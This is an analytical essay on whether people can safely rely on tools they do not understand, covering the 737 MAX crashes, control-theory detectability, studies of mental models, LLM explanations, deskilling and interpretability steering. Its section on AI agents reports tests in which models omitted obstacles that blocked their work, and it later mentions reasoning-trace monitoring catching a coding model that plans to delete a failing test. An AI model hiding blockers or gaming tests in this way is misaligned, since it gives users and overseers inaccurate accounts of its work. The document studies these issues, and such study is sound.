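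Buijsman and colleagues connect this to autonomy, which they divide into competence and authenticity, or having values that are really one's own. Competence depends partly on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. A doctor who feels unsure slows down and checks, but if nothing makes her doubt a wrong judgment, she carries on with it. They cite studies that found people struggle to judge when to rely on AI, with some accepting wrong advice and others rejecting advice that would have helped them.

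Buijsman and colleagues conclude that a person who depends on an AI system without failure signals has "significantly compromised" autonomy. This is plausible for a diagnosis that nobody can check quickly, but less so where the user has another way to find errors. A programmer can run the code that an AI tool has written, and a crash will alert her to a problem even if the tool didn't. They also accept that some losses of autonomy don't matter much. A coder who can no longer program unaided may be no worse off if she and the tool together produce better code than she used to write alone.

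### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation usually handles failure signals well because pilots memorize what to do when each warning light comes on. Buijsman and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX as a fatal exception. Two of these airliners crashed within five months of each other, after automation repeatedly pushed their noses down. The official accounts include *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, and *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The automation followed rules that engineers had written, so the difficulty of interpreting neural networks cannot explain why the pilots struggled.

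The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the plane's angle to the oncoming air, its angle of attack, was already high. Boeing partly compensated for this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. When that sensor's reading was high and a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

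On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one because of a calibration error during an earlier repair. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally warns that the plane is about to stall, and alerts appeared for mismatched speed and altitude readings. Once the crew had retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose. The pilots raised it, and MCAS lowered it again, more than 20 times in about six minutes. According to KNKT, the captain held the plane's altitude but then gave control to the first officer without mentioning how much correction the plane needed. The first officer corrected too little, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

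The flight manuals and the pilots' training did not mention MCAS. A message that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped the pilots identify the cause, but a mistake in development meant it worked only on planes with an optional display, which this one lacked. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s would have expected the message and could reasonably have concluded from its absence that the sensors agreed.

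A different crew had flown the same plane with the same fault the night before and landed safely. Their captain knew from talking to the engineer that the sensor had just been replaced, and KNKT believes this helped him identify the problem. The crew noticed that the plane was lowering its own nose, and the captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the motor that moves the stabiliser. When he reconnected it, the problem came back almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again and the pilots moved the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

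The crew that flew the plane before flight 610 had no more information about MCAS than the flight 610 crew did. They regained control because they could see what the plane was doing wrong and had a way to stop it, even though they did not know why it was happening. But the maintenance log entry left out the shaking control column and the use of the cut-out procedure, so the crew of flight 610 took off without this information.

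A useful failure signal has to help the user find the fault or choose a response, and adding warnings does not necessarily do that. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly, within three seconds by KNKT's account. Its simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the shaking column and conflicting instruments that a faulty sensor also produces. NTSB found that several simultaneous alerts can increase pilots' workload and make it harder to identify the right procedure. KNKT adds that the noise of the shaking column could have covered the sound of the trim wheel, which spins when the stabiliser moves and was one of the few direct signs of what MCAS was doing.

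It also has to come while a response is still possible. Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered that the flight manual include the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to use the cut-out switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced a similar fault, discussed the switches and apparently used them. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the stabiliser motor later had power again. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more, the plane pitched down, and all 157 people on board died.

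These accidents do not show how much the missing signals alone contributed. KNKT listed nine contributing factors to the Lion Air crash without ranking them, including faulty maintenance and poor coordination between the pilots. Still, Boeing's planned corrections addressed both the signals and the pilots' ability to recover. The new software compares the two sensors' readings, and if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, MCAS stays off and an indicator alerts the pilots. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and pilots can always counteract it by pulling on the column. Pilots can benefit from these changes without knowing how the software works.

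### When the signal depends on the tool's own report

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own. Its user often sees only a report at the end, so she may depend on the agent to tell her what went wrong. Suppose she asks it to add up a year's invoices and it cannot open the March file. If it returns a total without mentioning this, the job will look finished.

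OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on what the company calls "blocker deception". The test results below come from its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reported that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also reported that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

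Two tests cannot show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they are a reason not to assume that a newer model will give better failure signals. The user can sometimes create her own signal. If she asks for a subtotal for each month and gets only eleven, she can see that a month is missing. But she has to know what a complete job looks like, and she may not if she delegated the task because she didn't know how to do it.

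### A formal illustration of hidden effects

Some effects of a tool never appear in the results its user watches. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, helps show when such effects matter. The formal example below uses invented numbers and does not model any real AI product.

A system has a visible state *v* and a hidden state *h*. At each step the user chooses an input *u*, and the two states change as follows:

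*v* becomes 0.5*v* + *u*

*h* becomes 1.2*h* + *u*

An office might use AI to answer letters, with *v* as the backlog and *h* as the goodwill of its customers, each measured from its normal level. The manager sees only *v* and wants to bring it to zero. At the start, *v* is 1 and *h* is 0. She chooses *u* = −0.5, which brings *v* to zero at once, and it stays there if she does nothing more. But the same input moves *h* to −0.5. Because its distance from zero grows by a fifth at every step, *h* reaches about −3.1 ten steps later. By then the office has lost a great deal of goodwill, but the manager still sees a normal backlog.

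With 0.8 instead of 1.2, the first input still moves *h* to −0.5, but after ten more steps *h* is back to about −0.05. The manager has done the same thing and seen the same results, but this time her ignorance is harmless.

Control theorists use three terms to describe the difference:

- A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other.
- It is *observable* if the record of inputs and outputs is enough to work out its full state.
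- It is *detectable* if any part of the state that the outputs do not reveal dies away by itself.

Both versions of the example are controllable. In the first version, inputs of about 0.36 and then −0.43 bring *v* and *h* to zero together in two steps. The first input leaves the backlog larger than doing nothing would, so the manager is unlikely to try it if she can see only the backlog. Neither version is observable, because *h* has no effect on *v*. Only the version with 0.8 is detectable.

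In a linear system with fixed equations, each new state is a weighted sum of the old states and the inputs. By a standard theorem, a controller that receives only the outputs can make such a system settle at zero from every starting state if and only if the system is detectable and stabilisable. Stabilisable means that any part of the state that the inputs cannot influence dies away by itself, so every controllable system is stabilisable.

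The example shows why detectability is necessary. Two offices can have the same backlog while *h* starts at 0 in one and 0.01 in the other. The controller receives the same outputs from both, so it gives both the same inputs. Whatever those inputs are, the gap between the two hidden states grows by a fifth at each step, reaching about 2.4 after 30 steps, so at most one office can settle at zero.

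If the system is detectable, an engineer can build a controller that runs a copy of the system's equations alongside it. The controller corrects the copy whenever its predicted output differs from the real one, and sets the inputs based on the copy's state. The manager does not need to understand any of this, but the engineer has to know the equations.

The manager also cannot tell from *v* whether the hidden factor is 0.8 or 1.2, because the backlog behaves identically in both cases. Somebody has to measure *h* or study how it changes. A customer survey might be enough, even if it did not explain why goodwill was falling.

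The analogy with AI is limited because large AI models are not linear and companies change them. Nobody has a complete list of the hidden states, which could include the user's own habits and effects on people she never meets. The theorem also takes the goal as given, whereas people often revise their goals as they go. It gives a reason to ask whether a tool's unseen effects fade or build up, but because of these limits it cannot prove that controlling an AI system requires seeing into it.

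### Can reliability take the place of insight?

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend relying on AI in medicine without understanding how it works. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a general theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person with good eyesight can know that a bus is coming without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in believing the result of a reliable algorithm, even if nobody can follow its calculations.

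The doctor needs grounds for thinking that the algorithm is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma name four kinds. Developers can verify that the program does what they intended and validate its results against real cases. They can test its robustness, or whether its results hold up when conditions or assumptions change. The other two grounds are the algorithm's history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts in the field. Medicine already accepts some reliance without understanding. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

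A system's reliability depends on which group of cases it is measured on. Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 97% of patients in a group that makes up nine-tenths of the total, and for only 77% of the rest, so that it is right 95% of the time overall. A doctor whose patient belongs to the smaller group has good grounds for trusting the tool if she knows only the overall figure, but much weaker grounds if she also knows the figure for that group.

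Reliability can also vary from place to place. Many American hospitals have used a tool from Epic, a medical-records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed about two-thirds of those with sepsis. Durán and Jongsma could fairly answer that the tool was simply unreliable there, and that a good test revealed this without anyone explaining the tool's calculations. But a hospital has to run such a test, and repeat it when its patients or the software change.

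Andrew Smart and colleagues (2020) object on moral grounds in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. They think people who use machine learning already tend to accept reliabilism without saying so. But they argue that when the use of a system needs moral justification, reliable results cannot provide it, and organisations need robust human procedures around the system. Durán and Jongsma partly agree. They hold that reliability can justify a doctor's belief in a result but cannot by itself justify acting on it. For example, an algorithm may correctly predict that an operation would prolong a patient's life, but the patient may prefer not to spend her last year recovering from surgery.

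Computational reliabilism seems right about belief, since people would know very little if they had to understand every process they relied on. But it does not remove the need for access, because whoever verifies a program must usually be able to examine it, even if the doctor who uses it never does. A doctor who knows that the tool is right 95% of the time can judge how much to trust it in general, but still has no signal when it is wrong about a particular patient.

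### Six conditions

These arguments and cases suggest that acting through a tool without understanding it is enough when:

1. the user's goal is fixed, and the tool works towards that goal rather than a different one;
2. she can see whether she has achieved it;
3. failures announce themselves in time, in a form that helps her respond;
4. she can reverse errors at a cost she can bear;
5. hidden effects do not accumulate;
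6. someone with the necessary skill can look inside the tool when needed.

The list is a synthesis rather than a tested standard, and the conditions can partly make up for one another. If errors are cheap and easy to reverse, the user can manage with poor failure signals. The sixth condition matters most when the others are in doubt, because outside experts may be the only people who can discover that a hidden effect is building up. Applied to four familiar tools, the conditions give roughly these results:

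| Condition | Calculator | Navigation app | Diagnostic aid | Chatbot used for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal that the tool serves | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Visible success | Yes, with a rough check | Mostly | Late, or never | Rarely |
| Failures that announce themselves | Sometimes | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Reversible errors | Usually | Usually | Sometimes not | Depends on the decision |
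| No build-up of hidden effects | Mostly | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Someone can look inside | Yes | Yes, at the company | Varies | In part, at the developer |

People can rely on a calculator without understanding how it works, mainly because they can check its answers. If someone wants 37 × 48 but types 37 × 84, she gets 3,108, and she can see that something is wrong by estimating 40 × 50, or 2,000. Faults in the machine itself are very rare but can be harder to spot. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong. Most users would never have noticed, and only people who could examine the chip's design were able to find the cause and correct it.

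A navigation app is good enough for most journeys because its worst failures are obvious and delay the driver by a few minutes. She can't see whether another route would have been quicker, but she loses little by not knowing. A short delay matters more to an ambulance driver, who would need a better way to detect a bad route before taking it. Even while the app gets people to their destinations on time, it may gradually weaken both drivers' sense of direction and fill quiet streets with traffic. So a person can use the app competently on every trip without knowing enough to decide how much to depend on it.

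When a diagnostic aid such as a sepsis alarm stays silent, a nurse can't tell from the silence whether the patient is well or the system has missed a case, and by the time the symptoms are obvious the damage may be irreversible. An alarm with good overall accuracy is worth using as an extra check, but its accuracy is a poor reason to stop examining patients for whom it has not sounded. Staff who have depended on the alarm for years may also have become worse at recognising sepsis themselves.

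Chatbots do worst when users want advice about their lives. A woman might ask whether to confront her sister over an unpaid loan before she has decided whether she wants the money, an apology or to avoid a quarrel. The chatbot's answer may influence which of these she ends up wanting. Bad advice can read as fluently as good advice, and if the sisters stop speaking, she will never know whether a gentler approach would have worked. Repeated use may also affect her in ways she doesn't notice. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, said they could no longer go for a walk without it. These reports describe an effect that no single conversation would reveal, though they don't show how common such dependence is.

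The same woman could safely ask the same chatbot how to get red wine out of a tablecloth. She knows what she wants, she can try the method on a corner first, and the worst outcome is a ruined tablecloth.

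## Do people control a device better when they know how it works?

The woman with the stained tablecloth can use a chatbot without knowing how it works, but perhaps she would use it better if she knew. Long before today's AI, psychologists studied this kind of question by teaching some people how a device worked, teaching others only how to use it, and comparing the two groups.

### Learning a control panel

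*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) begins with two conflicting intuitions. Knowing how a machine works seems obviously useful for operating it, yet almost everybody can make an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network connects it. The test device was a small control panel with a power switch, a selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the operator's goal was to make one of the lights flash.

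Forty people learned ten procedures for the panel, two for normal operation and eight for faults. Half learned by rote. The others first studied the system behind the panel. The panel was supposedly a weapons console on the Starship Enterprise from *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship into an energy booster and then into two accumulators, which stored it. The selector determined which accumulator supplied the phaser bank, the part that fired. This group had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before moving on to the procedures.

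Both groups then received the same training in the procedures and had to perform each one correctly three times in a row. They took a test straight afterwards, a second test in which the researchers asked them to simplify the procedures where possible, and a third test a week later.

| Measure | Informed group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
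| Correct responses over all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
| Available short-cuts taken after a week | 48% | 16% |

The short-cuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made four of the procedures inefficient. For example, if the energy booster was broken, its light stayed off when the power came on, and no other part could work. The procedure people learned still had them set the selector and press the firing button before reporting the fault. Someone who knew that everything depended on the booster could see these steps were pointless. Skipping them is a small exercise of strong agency, because it means changing a procedure instead of just carrying it out.

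The informed group spent an average of 1,141 seconds learning the device's structure and saved only about 760 seconds in training. At that rate, the time saved would have equalled the time spent on the lesson after about 15 procedures. The informed group was significantly faster on only three of the ten procedures, two of which were the first to require switching from one accumulator to the other.

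One fault was no easier for the informed group. The phaser bank was broken, but the main accumulator's light was on, which showed that the accumulator had power and was working. Switching to the other accumulator was useless because both fed the same phaser bank, but most people switched anyway. In the final test, only two people in the informed group (11%) and four in the rote group (21%) got this fault right. Kieras and Bovair think people had merged the procedures into a single rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up. The informed group had learned enough to see that the rule was wrong here, but most of them didn't use that knowledge.

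In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five who knew the structure found a first working procedure in 7.4 actions on average, when the minimum was seven. Four of the other five first found an easier procedure that needed only five actions, but finding it took them 26 on average. Over the first two rounds of faults, the informed students averaged 8.8 actions and the others 16.9. The uninformed students mostly searched by trial and error. Some decided that the panel was behaving at random, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them.

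By their third round, however, the uninformed students needed about as few actions as the informed students had in their second. They had found similar procedures by trial and error, but it took them much longer. The extra time hardly matters on a toy console, where pressing a wrong button does no harm.

### Which knowledge helps

Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowing how a device works helps only if people can use the knowledge to infer what to do. This knowledge can be superficial. For example, an operator needs to know that the booster feeds the accumulators, but not how the booster works. The knowledge may be useless when a procedure is simple or well practised, such as using a telephone. They expected it to be most useful when people encounter a new device, deal with a fault, pursue a new goal or have forgotten part of a procedure.

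In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) tested which part of the lesson had helped. Thirty people had to work out how to operate the same kind of panel. Those who had learned which control governed which part took 6.3 actions on average, compared with 21.0 for those who had not. It made no difference whether the lesson mentioned *Star Trek* or used dull names such as "pulser".

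Some of the people who did not learn about the controls instead studied the principles behind the phaser, including an elaborate fictional physics of antimatter and "energon rings". They needed 17.7 actions, compared with 24.3 for people who learned nothing about the inside of the device. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

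A lot of public education about AI resembles the lesson on energon rings. Someone may learn that a neural network has layers and that training adjusts its weights, and still not know what to change when a chatbot misreads her request. It would probably help her more to know that the chatbot cannot access the attachment she mentioned, or that it is no longer using the start of a long conversation.

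### Teaching people how a recommender reasons

Unlike the phaser console, which followed a few fixed rules, a music recommender has to learn its user's taste. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an internet radio service called AuPair and asked 62 people to personalise it over five days. Users could rate songs, say that a song was too mellow, or tell a station to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music.

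Everyone received a 15-minute tutorial on using the service. A randomly chosen group of 30 spent another 15 minutes learning how it worked, including how it measured the similarity between artists and where it got the words to describe them. In principle, this could help them choose better instructions, such as a distinctive word like "Merseybeat", which steers the service more effectively than a common one like "oldies".

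The extra lesson improved understanding. The taught group scored higher on questions about which action would achieve a given result, both immediately and five days later. After using the service, the untaught group became more confident that they understood it, with their average rating rising from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, but their scores did not improve significantly.

However, the lesson did not significantly increase people's satisfaction with their playlists (*p* = 0.129). The lesson was randomly assigned, so this comparison is the best evidence on whether teaching people how the service worked improved their results, but it is inconclusive. AuPair's limited music library may have hidden a benefit, since some people wanted songs it didn't have.

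Kulesza and colleagues put more weight on a correlation. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the service had been worth the effort (*p* = 0.041). They also tended to be more satisfied, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053), and improvement in understanding accounted for only about 6% of the variation in satisfaction. Improvement was not randomly assigned, so the cause is uncertain. Someone who enjoyed the service may have paid closer attention to it and so learned more.

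The lesson may also have raised people's general confidence with computers, which increased for 22 of the 30 people who received the lesson and 16 of the 32 who did not. The researchers found that 22 out of 30 differed significantly from an even split, but comparing the two groups directly is a fairer test and gives a *p*-value of about 0.06.

A human tutor gave these lessons, but most software has to provide explanations on screen. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people paper explanations of a music recommender's choices, which varied in accuracy and completeness. People who received the fullest version achieved three of the four highest scores for understanding, although the researchers had expected it to overwhelm them. People trusted very simplified explanations less. The group was too small to settle how much detail is best. Kulesza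 and colleagues also cite a finding by Bunt and colleagues that people have very little interest in explanations of a system they can't directly control.

### Seeing the model and missing the mistake

Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at catching its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a formula that added a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 for every bathroom. Some people saw the whole formula, and others saw only which features it used and what it predicted. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in people's estimates came from what they could see.

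In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they did not follow the model's predictions for ordinary apartments any more closely than people who saw no formula, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet. The model valued it at $1.5 million, which was far too much. People who saw the two-feature formula estimated $1.48 million on average. In general, people who saw a formula corrected the price less than those who did not. The same happened in the second experiment, which used prices closer to the US average.

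There was no such difference in the third experiment, where people estimated the price of every apartment themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment, and that pricing the apartment first had made them look at it properly. In the fourth experiment, they showed some people a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula again corrected the price less. Both groups corrected the price more when they got the message, and the difference between them disappeared.

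Anyone who thought about the formula's $350,000 per bathroom could have predicted that the model would overvalue a tiny apartment with three bathrooms. But people had to notice the bathrooms first, and seeing the formula seems to have made that less likely. The message worked as a failure signal, but the researchers could write it because they knew which apartments were odd. A real system would need some way to detect unusual cases.

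### Why the task matters

The control panel and the apartment price experiments were difficult for different reasons. On the panel, people could see that the light wasn't flashing but didn't know what to do next, and knowing how the parts were connected let them work it out. In the price experiments, everyone knew they had to enter a price. The hard part was noticing that something was wrong, and seeing the formula didn't help with that.

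Kieras and Bovair's conclusion fits both results, because knowing the mechanism helped where people could use that knowledge to choose an action. AuPair is an intermediate case. Knowing how it reasoned could help users choose among its many controls, but the right result was a matter of taste and depended on which songs were available.

The amount of teaching differed too. The panel's operators studied its structure for about 19 minutes and passed a quiz on it. The people estimating prices read a short description of the model and answered one question about how many features it used. Some of the difference in results may come from how well people had learned the mechanism. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of task with equal teaching, so the type of task is a plausible but untested explanation.

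### Explanations from language models

Large language models, the models behind chatbots, can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, including a wrong one. Some also write out their working before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace. Neither directly shows the underlying calculation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that a trace may not accurately represent what the model computed. Experiments with these explanations therefore test how people respond to a plausible account of how a system reached its answer, which may be less informative than seeing the actual process.

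Palod and colleagues showed 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. They chose problems that participants could follow but probably not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether answers were right or wrong.

People who saw only the answers accepted 57% of them. Those who also saw a reasoning trace accepted 65%, and those who saw an explanation arguing for the answer accepted 66%. Much of the increase came from people accepting more correct answers, but they did not become better at spotting wrong ones. The reported figures imply that they rejected about 47% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 45% with a trace and 42% with an explanation in favour. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, they rejected about 53%. Each of these figures rests on roughly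 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures are slightly more favorable. Among people who saw no explanation, 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. People who saw a trace correctly judged 60% of all answers, the same as those who saw both sides of the argument, compared with 54% for those who saw no explanation.

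Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation varied with the task. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a panel missing from a pattern of shapes. People answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy was 37% when they answered alone, 50% after they saw the AI's answer and 49% after the explanation, though the explanation made them more confident. In a second study, with 100 people and similar puzzles, adding explanations or probabilities to the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy.

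The third study used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Its 80 participants saw answers from ChatGPT-5, of which the researchers had arranged for 60% to be correct. The model's own explanations made a large difference:

| | Answer only | Answer with the model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions people got right | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Correct AI answers people agreed with | 62.5% | 89.2% |
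| Wrong AI answers people corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |

Only the group that saw these explanations did better than the AI's own 60%. It also did better than a group that read explanations written by experts, but it still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

A likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against the written question step by step, while a description of shapes is harder to compare with a picture. But the visual studies used explanations from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the LSAT explanations may just have been better. The participants in Palod and colleagues' study also had written arguments, but they often lacked the knowledge to check them.

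Even people who can check an argument may not bother if they already agree with its conclusion. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Those who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and notice fewer errors. They found missing steps the hardest to detect, which is unsurprising, since a reader has to know what should have been there.

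Sources may be more useful because they let people check an answer against something other than the model's own account. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that providing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. It presumes that sources would not have this effect if they were junk or their links were broken.

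The older pattern holds in part. Explanations from language models can make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at spotting errors, but they can help a lot when people can check them. More capable models released since these experiments may write clearer explanations, but they may also make mistakes that are harder to find.

### Does relying on AI erode the skill to check it?

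Someone who inspects a system only when necessary still needs the skill to do it, and relying on AI could weaken that skill. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which experts get worse because they stop practising, from never-skilling, in which beginners never become good.

In a randomised trial reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

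The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, about 15% of the available marks, although the paper gives the figure as 17%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), the skill people most need when they check an AI's work. This may be because the group without AI got more practice at debugging. Its typical programmer ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. On average, the AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

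Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it repeatedly to find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
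| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable. The table suggests a way to learn with AI but does not show that it would work for everyone.

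The trial lasted about an hour, and its participants did not need Trio for their jobs. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They did worse at learning something new, which is different from losing a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that do the whole job to have a larger effect, because they require even less participation, but the trial did not test this.

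*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several other trials, which had mixed results. In a trial of 117 people, Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. In trials totalling 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but harmed people's later work without it, mainly among those who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

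Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it. The programmers showed a similar pattern, though here too people had chosen how to use the AI.

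There is less evidence about experienced professionals. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without AI, they found such growths in about 28% of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only about 22% afterwards. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but the study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain part of the fall.

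Pilots who rely on automation may keep some skills better than others. In 2014 Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the plane by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The researchers had not tested the pilots earlier in their careers, so they could not measure a decline. But pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

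## Does seeing inside an AI model make it possible to steer it?

The doctors and pilots in these studies could examine only what their equipment displayed. Researchers with a copy of a language model can record every number it computes, and many hope to use this access to correct the computations that cause its mistakes. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish diagnosis (finding the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour) from intervention (manipulating those parts to change what the model does). They complain that earlier surveys often blurred the two. Several recent experiments have tested whether a good diagnosis makes a successful intervention possible.

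### Three ways of observing a language model

The easiest way to observe a model is to read its written reasoning, or reasoning trace. A programmer might see that a coding model plans to delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking a model's actions and outputs alone. Developers often have a second AI model read the trace. But the trace may not match the computation that produced the answer.

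The other two methods examine the calculation itself. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. The activations change with the input text, while the model's weights stay the same.

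A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish medical emergencies from routine messages. They run messages that doctors have already labelled through the model and record the activations, *h*, at one layer. They then find a set of weights, *w*, that makes the weighted sum *w*·*h* high for emergencies and low for everything else. The probe's estimate is

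*P*(emergency) = *σ*(*w*·*h* + *b*),

where *b* is an adjustable number and *σ* is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the probe also works on messages it was not trained on, the activations at that layer contain the information. The model may or may not use that information when it writes its answer.

A probe can find only what its trainers have labelled. Researchers can look for patterns without labels by decomposing the activations into features. This is hard because models seem to represent more concepts than they have numbers to store them in, so a single number may respond to several unrelated topics. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a much larger set of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used some autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which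 roughly ten were active for a typical token. Researchers still have to work out what each feature represents. They often use another language model, which looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "baseball", that may be wrong.

### Three ways of changing its behaviour

A user can change what a model does by giving it an instruction, such as "answer in one sentence". The model processes the instruction in the same way as the rest of the text, so the user does not need to know how that processing works.

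Retraining adjusts the model's weights further, using examples of the behaviour the developers want. A version called LoRA needs less computation because it keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. Developers can do either without knowing which part of the model produces the behaviour.

Steering leaves the weights alone and alters the activations while the model runs. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, give the basic formula as

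*h*′ = *h* + *αw*,

where *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *w* is a direction (a list of the same length) and *α* is the strength. Researchers can take the direction from a probe or a feature. They can also average the activations for texts that show a behaviour and for texts that don't, and use the difference.

An invented example with only two activations shows what steering does and doesn't guarantee. Let *h* be (1, 3) and let *w* be (0.8, 0.6), the direction a probe uses to detect emergencies. The probe's weighted sum is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Steering with a strength of 2 gives

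(1, 3) + 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2.6, 4.2),

and the weighted sum rises to 4.6. It had to rise, because adding a multiple of *w* always increases the amount of *w* in the activations.

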